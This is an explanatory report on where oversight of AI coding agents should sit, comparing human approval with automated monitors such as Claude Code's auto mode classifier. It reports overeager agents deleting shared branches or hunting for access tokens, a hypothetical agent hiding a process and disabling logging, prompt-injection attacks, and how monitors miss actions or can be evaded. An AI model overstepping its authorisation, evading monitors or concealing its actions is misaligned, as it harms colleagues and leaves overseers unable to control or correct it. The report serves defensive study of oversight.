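# Where human oversight of AI should sit: human reviewers and automated monitoring agents

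## What is being overseen, and where can a check be placed?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act as well as answer, such as by running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents. Overseeing an agent means judging what it is about to do, or has just done, and having some power to stop or reverse it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. A second AI system can now do much of this work, and the dispute over where oversight should sit is about which judgements people should make and which they should leave to that system.

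Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, so a coding agent is a convenient example. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, describes a case from an internal incident log. An engineer asked the agent to clean up old branches. A branch is a separate line of work in a version-control system, the software that keeps earlier states of a project's code. Some branches exist only on the engineer's own machine, while remote branches sit on a server that her colleagues share. She may have meant only the local branches, but the agent listed the remote ones, built a pattern to pick out those that were old, and issued a command to delete them.

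The coding agent is the working agent, the system that does the task. The engineer is the human reviewer if she approves or refuses the deletion, or examines it later, but a colleague or a security team could also fill this role. A monitoring agent, or monitor, is an AI system that judges the working agent's actions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, a second model reads the proposed command and allows or blocks it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the engineer wants the branches deleted and, at the same time, has to judge whether the agent is deleting them in an acceptable way.

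### Five places for a check

The earliest place for a check is the plan. Before the agent touches anything, it can set out what it intends to do, and if the plan mentions remote branches, the engineer can strike them out. A reviewer can redirect the whole task at this stage but cannot stop a step that the plan leaves out, and Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of plans and 3% of requests to run a single command. Closer attention may explain part of that gap, but a plan also offers more to disagree with, on taste as much as on safety, so the figures do not establish that people catch more dangerous actions when reviewing plans.

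A gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs. The deletion waits until the judge allows it, so the gate is the last place where anyone can prevent an irreversible harm outright. Few systems gate everything. In auto mode, the agent may read files freely, and edits inside the project folder skip the monitor because the engineer can inspect them through version control. Most shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the folder go to the monitor. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system passes the case to a person, which is called escalation. A gate delays every action it covers. If the judge is a person, it also takes up their attention, and the loss of scrutiny that follows many repeated requests is called approval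 fatigue.

A person can instead watch the agent as it runs and interrupt it. Interrupting prevents only what the agent has not yet done. If it deletes branches one at a time, an alert observer loses two or three, but if it deletes them all in one command, the observer is too late. Anthropic's usage study found that people moved towards this style as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is a poor measure of how often people prevented harm, because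 the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow or excessive (17%).

The working agent can also stop and ask. In the same data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only when the agent notices that it is unsure, so an agent that simply assumes "old branches" means remote ones will not ask.

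After-the-fact review examines the record once the action has run. It comes too late to prevent that action, but it lets people reverse what can be reversed, limit the spread of harm from what can't, and change the instructions for next time. Its value depends partly on how many actions are irreversible. Anthropic put the share at 0.8%, giving an email to a customer as an example. That figure relies on Claude's own classification of single actions, and in a sample of nearly a million it still amounts to about 8,000 actions. The value of review also depends on what the reviewer reads. Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and the engineer would not learn from the finished code that the agent had deleted a branch along the way.

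The last place for a check is a periodic audit of the whole arrangement. The auditor tests the checks themselves, for instance by planting actions known to be dangerous and counting how many get through. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's August announcement. An audit can also reveal that a gate no longer holds actions for approval. In June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing permissions broad enough to let almost any command run without asking them. An audit can't restore a deleted branch, but it lowers the odds of losing another.

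### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Policy documents usually describe these arrangements with the metaphor of a loop. A human "in the loop" takes a direct part in the process, typically because the system cannot act without a human command. A human "on the loop" supervises and can override a system that acts by itself. A human "out of the loop" neither takes part nor supervises. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

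DiNapoli, a United States Army lawyer, thinks the vocabulary is no longer useful, because whether someone is in, on or out of the loop depends on how one defines the process. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because he steers and decides when to switch the system on. If the process is keeping a distance from the car in front, the driver only watches, and is on the loop. Similarly, the engineer who approves a plan and goes to lunch is in the loop for the clean-up but out of it for the deletion.

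His second complaint is that "human in the loop" sets no minimum quality of involvement, and a person who clicks "approve" without reading is in the loop by any definition. Anthropic, for example, reports that 73% of the agent actions it sampled appear to have a human in the loop "in some way", which leaves open whether that person approved a plan, approved the command or could interrupt. Stating where the check is placed and who does the judging is more informative.

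### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's engineering post lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The first is overeagerness, where the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent that hits a login error halfway through a task might search the machine's settings for other access tokens (digital keys to accounts) without asking. The agent has no hostile reasoning to detect, and its behaviour looks like ordinary persistence.

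An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. For example, a user says "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster. The agent looks up what is running, picks the job with the closest name and tries to delete it, though that job may belong to somebody else. Honest mistakes and overeagerness are not sharply distinct. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to both a misinterpreted instruction and overeagerness.

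Prompt injection redirects an agent from the user's task to an attacker's through instructions hidden in material the agent reads. For example, an attacker might add a line to a project file with instructions to send the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent might comply.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, and it described no incidents. In a hypothetical case, an agent trying to keep itself running starts a hidden background process and switches off the logging that would reveal it.

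Blocking the action works in all four cases, whatever the cause, but the judge needs different information for each. Stopping the search for tokens requires knowing what the engineer authorised, and saving the colleague's job requires knowing who owns it. The command alone is enough to show that sending passwords to an unknown address is wrong. A misaligned model's individual actions may all look harmless, and only its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, might reveal its goal. The cause also affects where a check can help. For example, an injected instruction typically reaches the agent when it opens the file, after the engineer has approved the plan.

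### Misses and false alarms

Any check can make two kinds of error. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 harmless, and two checks, one stricter than the other, each evaluate all 100.

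| | 10 dangerous actions | 90 harmless actions | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious check | blocks 9, passes 1 | blocks 18, passes 72 | 1 in 10 = 10% | 18 in 90 = 20% |
| Permissive check | blocks 7, passes 3 | blocks 2, passes 88 | 3 in 10 = 30% | 2 in 90 ≈ 2% |

The two rates trade off against each other because dangerous and harmless actions can look alike. A command to delete branches looks the same whether or not the engineer asked for it. In effect, a judge rates how suspicious each action is and blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also blocks more of the harmless ones that resemble them. A check that blocks everything never misses a dangerous action, but it is useless. Both rates can fall together only if the judge gets better at telling the cases apart, through more information or sounder judgement.

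Auto mode's monitor shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses within one system. Its fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its own staff's work and misses on 52 real overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure, because each of the 52 actions accounts for about two percentage points.

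The share of blocked actions that are dangerous also depends on how common dangerous actions are, so neither rate is enough to determine it. As an illustration, if one action in a thousand were dangerous, a monitor with those final rates would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in 100,000, along with about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistaken. Approval rates are affected by this too. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's August count, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Measuring a reviewer's miss rate requires knowing which actions were dangerous.

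### Machines that watch machines

Control systems that run without a human were already a recognised category in the NASA review of 1965. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni made an early and explicit proposal that AI systems should have AI overseers. They observed that every society puts a second layer over its front-line workers, such as accountants in businesses and principals in schools. They argued that AI needed the same, and that people could not supply it alone. AI systems go on learning after release and may drift from their programmers' guidelines, and "no mortal can monitor these changes, let alone in real time". The Etzionis added that the systems' workings are opaque and that they make many choices without human input.

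Etzioni and Etzioni called programs that oversee other AI systems "AI Guardians" and gave them different jobs. An interrogator would find out why a fleet of drones kept crashing, an auditor would examine a hospital system's treatment recommendations, and an enforcer would warn a military contractor about weak cyber defences and report the contractor if it did nothing. A monitor, the role closest to today's monitoring agent, would keep a self-driving car from learning to speed from the drivers around it. Their companion law article, *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), divided AI into "operational" programs, which do the work, and "oversight" programs, which review the operational programs' decisions and keep them within the law.

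The Etzionis foresaw the objection that a guardian would have to be cleverer than the system it guards. They answered that a household circuit breaker is reliable even though it is far simpler than the wiring it protects. The analogy is limited, because a breaker responds only to current, and no comparable quantity indicates whether an engineer meant to include her remote branches. They also addressed the question of who guards the guardians, replying that humans should have the ultimate say and that every system, including the overseers, should have an off switch.

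This was a call for research, and there was no working guardian to test. That autumn, course slides at the University of Washington described the idea to students as AIs that watch other AIs. *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) raised it again, when more than 1,000 technology executives, researchers and scholars asked for a six-month halt to advanced AI development. By August 2026 a monitor of this general kind was the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers.

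### The usual contrast, as claims to test

People who compare human reviewers with automated monitors tend to make several claims at once, each of which could turn out false. They say that humans are informed but slow and persuadable, and that monitors are consistent but uninformed.

- A human reviewer understands what the user wanted, and a monitor does not. This is most credible when the reviewer is the engineer herself, at the start of the task. It is less so for a colleague, or for her after two hours of output that she has skimmed. The monitor's ignorance, for its part, depends on what its designers show it.
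- A human reviewer slows down and tires, and a monitor applies one standard throughout. Etzioni and Etzioni wrote that their guardians "would not tire" of checking the speed limit. Consistency is a different thing from accuracy, though, and a monitor that passes the same dangerous command every time is perfectly consistent.
- A human reviewer can be talked round, and a monitor cannot. Anthropic's design already gives some reason for doubt: the company hides the working agent's explanations from the monitor because a persuasive one could lead it to the wrong decision.
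- The weaknesses of one are the strengths of the other, so that using both is safer than using either. This holds only if the two err on different cases. Where their errors are correlated, meaning that both tend to pass the same dangerous actions, the second judge adds delay and little protection.

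## How well do people catch dangerous actions, and can they do better?

Psychologists and engineers knew long before AI agents existed that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely goes wrong. Several things make a reviewer less effective, some within a minute and others over a year. The engineer who asked an agent to clean up her old branches could run into all of them in the same job.

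### Why review gets worse

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, can affect her on the first prompt of the morning. The agent gives her a finished proposal, which saves her from having to form her own view. If it proposes to delete fourteen branches that nobody has touched since spring, she will probably check whether they look old. She is less likely to ask whether she wanted to delete anything from the shared server. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related bias called anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before making up their own minds.

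Approval fatigue takes longer to set in, perhaps a few hours. Each prompt looks much like the one before, and approving has never caused her a problem, while reading carefully takes time on every request, so she learns to click without reading carefully. People respond the same way to repeated browser security warnings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests, and one complained that reviewing defeats the point of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

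People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues showed this prevalence effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), an experiment in which volunteers looked for a tool among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe's group found that people could still tell the two kinds of picture apart as well as before, but after long stretches without a target they wanted more evidence before reporting one.

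Reading a command differs from searching a picture, so the effect may not be the same size, but the circumstances are similar. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, who runs security at the financial technology company Infineo, guesses that perhaps 99% of what reviewers see from an AI system is fine, and expects them to miss the one item they should question. That is one manager's impression, but his team's agents can produce dozens of proposed code changes a day, and each needs a person's approval.

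Skill declines even more slowly. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer do the work by hand get worse at it, and they have to take over when something abnormal is happening and the work is hardest. The more reliable the machine, the less practice they get. Similarly, an engineer who has let an agent handle version control for a year may no longer notice the one word in a command that makes it act on the shared server.

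Finally, she has a stake in the decision because she wants the branches deleted. Refusing a command delays her work immediately, whereas approving a bad one usually does no harm, and any harm may come later or fall on her colleagues.

These causes need different remedies. A break may restore a reviewer's attention, but it won't restore a lost skill, and restoring either won't change what she gains by clicking "approve".

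### What users of coding agents do

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Its August figure was 97%, which means the rejection rate had fallen by more than half. The drop could reflect growing fatigue, but it could also reflect a better agent that proposes fewer commands that deserve a refusal, or a change in method, since Anthropic does not explain whether it counted the same way both times.

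In the August announcement, Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, yet it argues that so high a rate suggests many users click through by reflex. Many may well do so, but the rate is very weak evidence for it. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* her false-alarm rate. She approves the harmless requests that she doesn't turn down, plus the dangerous ones that she misses:

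approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *pm*

Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. One reviewer stops every dangerous request (*m* = 0) and refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones because she would rather do the task another way, so she approves 97% overall. A second reviewer reads nothing and refuses 3% of requests at random. He also approves 97%, but he misses 97% of the dangerous ones. When danger is this rare, catching every dangerous request instead of none changes the approval rate by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

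Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything they see, but that rate doesn't establish how well they catch dangerous actions either.

People's settings are more informative, because someone who has switched the prompts off is not reviewing actions before they run. In June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had sweeping standing permissions, with 5% allowing any shell command outright and another 43% letting the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice amounts to the same thing. The share of users with hand-written rules for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either bypassed the prompts this way or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, but this figure combines a drastic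 choice with a fairly ordinary one.

Giving up permission prompts may be sensible when the agent works in a good sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can reach. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, 82% said they were more willing to grant a request when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's figures do not separate sandboxed sessions from those in which the agent had unrestricted access to someone's laptop.

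In the same survey, 48% of respondents said they carefully read the requests they still get, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on themselves. However, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but reviewers have to notice that a request is unusual before they decide to read it, and someone who is skimming may not notice.

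In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 to find out whether people who are careful about an agent's code are also careful about its actions. Of those surveyed, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer can therefore inspect every line of the finished program and still approve, without close review, a command that copies a password file, because that command never appears in the program. Only a fifth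 of respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done.

Developers who knew about the dangers tended to review actions less carefully. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those aware of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. I would not conclude from this that awareness makes people careless.

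Respondents who tick many boxes on every question would produce the same pattern. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that warnings about risk are enough to make people read.

The surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers, and approving an action without close review is not the same as approving a dangerous one. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command that the experimenters had planted, which is better evidence of poor review than any approval rate. Anthropic had conceded in March that switching to a monitor is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action before approving it. The surveys suggest that such people are less common than designers of permission prompts assume.

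### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires, and current designs speed this up. Agents produce long records faster than anyone can follow, and the companies that build them tell users to check the results without giving them the means to do so. Users gradually shift from taking part to watching. They lose track of what the agent is doing, and later they lose the skill to judge it.

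Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that runs through training. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. Suppose a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will reinforce whatever led her to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next reviewer then finds it harder to see what is wrong, and approves faster. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers use approval as a measure of well-checked work and reviewers approve work they haven't checked well. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn which failures its reviewers tend to overlook.

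The evidence is uneven. Respectable laboratory work from before AI agents supports the claim that people lose track of a process they only watch. In 1995, for example, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people who had left decisions to an automated adviser were slower to decide for themselves once it failed.

The most striking study cited on lasting loss of skill is about colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The share of these unaided examinations in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors had also been using AI to help them look for growths, which is a different job from approving an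 agent's commands.

Other evidence is weaker. A preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found less connectivity between brain regions in those who used a language model. This is weak evidence that a reviewer would miss a dangerous deletion. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on blog posts and a Reddit thread to show that approving an agent's actions is tedious, but these show only that some people find it tedious. In the most relevant study, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers who use software agents. They documented shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests, but interviews at one point in time can't show that anyone's judgement declined.

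Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop a potential one, and no study they cite has observed all of it. They have evidence for one link, from experiments in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. They lack evidence that approvals given by tired reviewers reach the training data in quantity, and that agents' style shifts as a result. To look for that shift, they propose tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue. They also observe that developers increasingly train models on ratings from other models, which they see as further weakening human correction. That is fair, but it would also make the loop less important, since fewer approvals from tired reviewers would feed into training.

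The evidence is mixed on whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners, which may be a sign of learning, but a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents had grown less careful. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents differ from search engines because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The case that people now review agents badly is strong, but the claim that reviewing agents makes them permanently worse at it, though plausible, rests mostly on evidence from other kinds of work.

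### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies but test none of them. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from medicine, aviation, airport security and laboratory tasks.

Deliberate friction makes the reviewer think before she can approve. She might have to write down what she expects the agent to do before she sees its proposal, which protects her from anchoring. She might also have to answer a question at a risky moment, such as which assumption her approval rests on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who made decisions with an AI system's advice. People relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

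That dislike matters more with agents than it did in the laboratory, because users of coding agents can often turn the friction off. Permission prompts are one form of friction, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions already begin without them. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. To keep users from turning off extra questions, designers will have to reserve them for the few actions that can't be undone.

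One way to ration attention is to let users decide in advance which actions need their approval. In an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own rules about which consequences to allow. The participants' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Most of these rules were set to "ask me", so the decisions came back to the participants during the day, and a human explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Zhou and colleagues had people confirm work partway through a task and not only at the end. Their 48 participants preferred this, but that doesn't show they caught more problems.

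Better displays would show the engineer what a command will do, in terms she can check. For the branch deletion, the display might list the branches, who owns them, and whether anyone can restore them. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing clearly whether an action can be undone and separating what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user meant. They also recommend that tools stop treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

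In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file) were less likely to approve four types of action without close review. This correlation is the closest thing to evidence here. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But two of the four types, reading sensitive files and accessing personal or confidential data, may not show up in a diff at all. It seems at least as likely that people who read diffs are more careful in general. Fuller explanations can also backfire. Mitchell and colleagues note that explanations may be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and one written by the working agent may be more persuasive than informative.

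The usual advice for lapses of attention is to take breaks and rotate tasks. In *Rest is Best*, Helton and Russell (2015) compared rest with switching to other tasks during long periods of watching for rare signals, and found that rest helped most. This is a reason for caution about moving tired reviewers straight into other demanding work. There is better evidence for alternating between doing a task and watching a machine do it. In a 1996 flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants monitor an automated engine display while handling other tasks. All of them were poor at noticing automation failures. Some then ran the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and after the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than those who had only watched.

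Regular practice without AI applies the same idea over months rather than minutes. The engineer might do her own version control one day a week so that she can still recognize a dangerous command. The colonoscopy study gives a reason for such practice, but it did not test whether practice prevents the decline. Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial of breaks, rotation or unaided practice among people who oversee AI agents.

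Role separation addresses the reviewer's stake in the decision. Someone who gains nothing from the clean-up decides whether the deletion may run, and the employer stops rewarding people for the volume of work they approve. Mitchell and colleagues support this with reasoning familiar from auditing, but not with an experiment. The drawback is that a colleague who is less eager to delete the branches also knows less about which ones the person who asked for the clean-up meant.

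### Planted tests

None of these measures shows whether a particular reviewer is catching anything. Airport security uses threat image projection to solve this problem, because a screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb. From time to time, the scanner's software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or explosive into the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener judges the bag as usual. She then sees a message confirming that the threat she reported was a test or identifying the one she missed, and the software records the result.

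The planted images measure her miss rate, which ordinary work cannot do when real threats almost never appear. They also give her feedback and make targets less rare, both of which are directly relevant to the prevalence effect. In the 2007 experiments, Wolfe's group tried several ways of getting people to keep a sensible threshold, and most failed. Short bursts of practice worked when targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. Afterwards, they kept the better threshold through stretches in which targets were rare and they got no feedback.

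An agent's software could similarly replace the text of a waiting command with a dangerous one and, if the reviewer approved it, run nothing and tell her what she had missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such planted errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a rotation or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that the swap is technically workable with people reviewing a coding agent. But it planted only one command per session, to measure how people performed, so it provides no evidence that repeated tests with feedback would make them better. Of all the remedies, repeated testing with feedback has the clearest mechanism, and a trial of it would be fairly cheap to run.

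Estimating one reviewer's miss rate takes a lot of planted commands. Someone who misses two out of ten has an estimated miss rate of 20%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Results for a whole team, or for one person over several months, are more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that these records are a form of workplace surveillance, which a manager could use in performance reviews, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better. For example, a reviewer who can recognise the planted commands will catch them and keep skimming the rest.

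Writing the test commands is the harder problem. A command that sends passwords to an unknown address is wrong in nearly any project, just as a gun in a suitcase is a threat whoever packed it. But deleting remote branches is wrong only if the engineer didn't want them deleted, and the person planting the test may not know what she wanted. Planted commands will therefore tend to be blatant. They could measure quite well whether an engineer notices password theft without showing whether she would stop the deletion of her colleagues' branches.

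## How does a monitoring agent decide?

A monitoring agent doesn't tire, but like the person who writes test commands, it may not know what the engineer wanted. In the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed, the monitor is a language model. Its developer gives it written rules, some record of the session and the action in question, and it returns a verdict. Much of the design work is deciding which actions to send to the model, how much of the record to include, and what happens when the model flags an action. The first two choices matter because every call takes time and costs money.

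### Auto mode: fixed rules, then a model

In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules settle many actions before they reach the monitor, which Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first compares an action with the user's own rules, which may allow it, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a blanket permission for Python, because it would keep the potentially most damaging commands from reaching the classifier. A narrow rule, such as one that permits a project's tests, stays in force. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code allows an action that only reads, or that edits files inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

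Unless the engineer has a rule that covers the branch deletion, the classifier judges it. The classifier receives the command, her messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read.

Anthropic wrote most of the classifier's instructions, which are fixed for all users. The classifier must judge an action by its effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to work out what the script does, and it must treat a chain of commands as one action. Anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. Users can edit the rest, which lists the servers and services that count as internal, the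 kinds of action to block, and the exceptions.

The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer, and any action it passes runs. If the filter flags an action, the model reads the same material again with an instruction to reason before answering, and only this second answer can block the action. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the system can reuse nearly all of the computation from the first reading. Most actions pass the filter, so the second stage, which takes more compute, runs on only a small share of them.

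Anthropic gives the branch deletion as an example of what the classifier should block, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The engineer can lift such a block, but only with a precise instruction. Under the current rules, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the history on the shared server) isn't enough, because she hasn't named the branch. If she names it, her approval normally covers that one action. Anthropic doesn't let her lift some blocks through instructions, including the one on sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them, she must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

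Other additions supply the classifier with facts that a command does not contain. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether the project has any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination may be a leak to a public one. Some rules block a command when a fact is missing. For example, a delete command may refer to its target by a variable, a name that stands for some folder. If nothing in the conversation defines the variable, the classifier blocks the command because it can't determine what would be deleted. The agent can try again with the folder's path written out.

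A separate detector, the prompt-injection probe, scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe attaches a warning but still lets the text through. An attacker therefore has to evade the probe or get the agent to ignore the warning, and then steer the agent into an action that is accepted by the classifier, which does not receive the attacker's text.

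When an agent hands part of a job to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent. If the first agent decided on its own to delete remote branches and passed the job on, the deletion would look fully authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task at handover, each of the subagent's actions, and the subagent's whole history at the end. If that history is suspicious, the result still comes back, but with a security warning.

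Auto mode has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview that Team customers had to switch on. It became the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. The documentation now lists it as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's health-privacy settings. The classifier's errors therefore affect many people who never chose to use one.

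### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's March 2026 error rates are for the classifier running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic tested the classifier on its staff's ordinary work, the 52 overeager actions, and synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
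| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch overeager actions that the filter missed. Based on these figures, it released about 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed and about 11% of the overeager ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if false alarms are a serious problem, but it more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through.

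The classifier missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions, or about nine. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count, runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The miss rate for data theft is much more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, and the difference between the two rates is too large to be due to chance. One likely reason for the difference is that the command alone often reveals a theft, but not an overeager action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

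The interval accounts only for sampling error. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these actions to compare versions of the classifier and to set how cautious the fast filter is, which tends to make the result look better than it should. On the other hand, the classifier now runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, by default, and Anthropic has added many rules. The March figures are the most detailed account of how auto mode errs, but they describe an earlier version.

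### When danger is rare

If one action in a thousand is dangerous, only about one in six of the classifier's blocks is correct. The general formula, in which *p*, *m* and *f* again stand for the share of dangerous actions, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, is:

share of blocks that are correct = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The answer depends heavily on *p*, as the March error rates show when applied to 10,000 actions.

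| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Fast filter alone: correct and mistaken flags | Both stages: correct and mistaken blocks | Share of final blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 850 | 1 and 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 and 849 | 8 and 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 93 and 842 | 83 and 40 | 68% |

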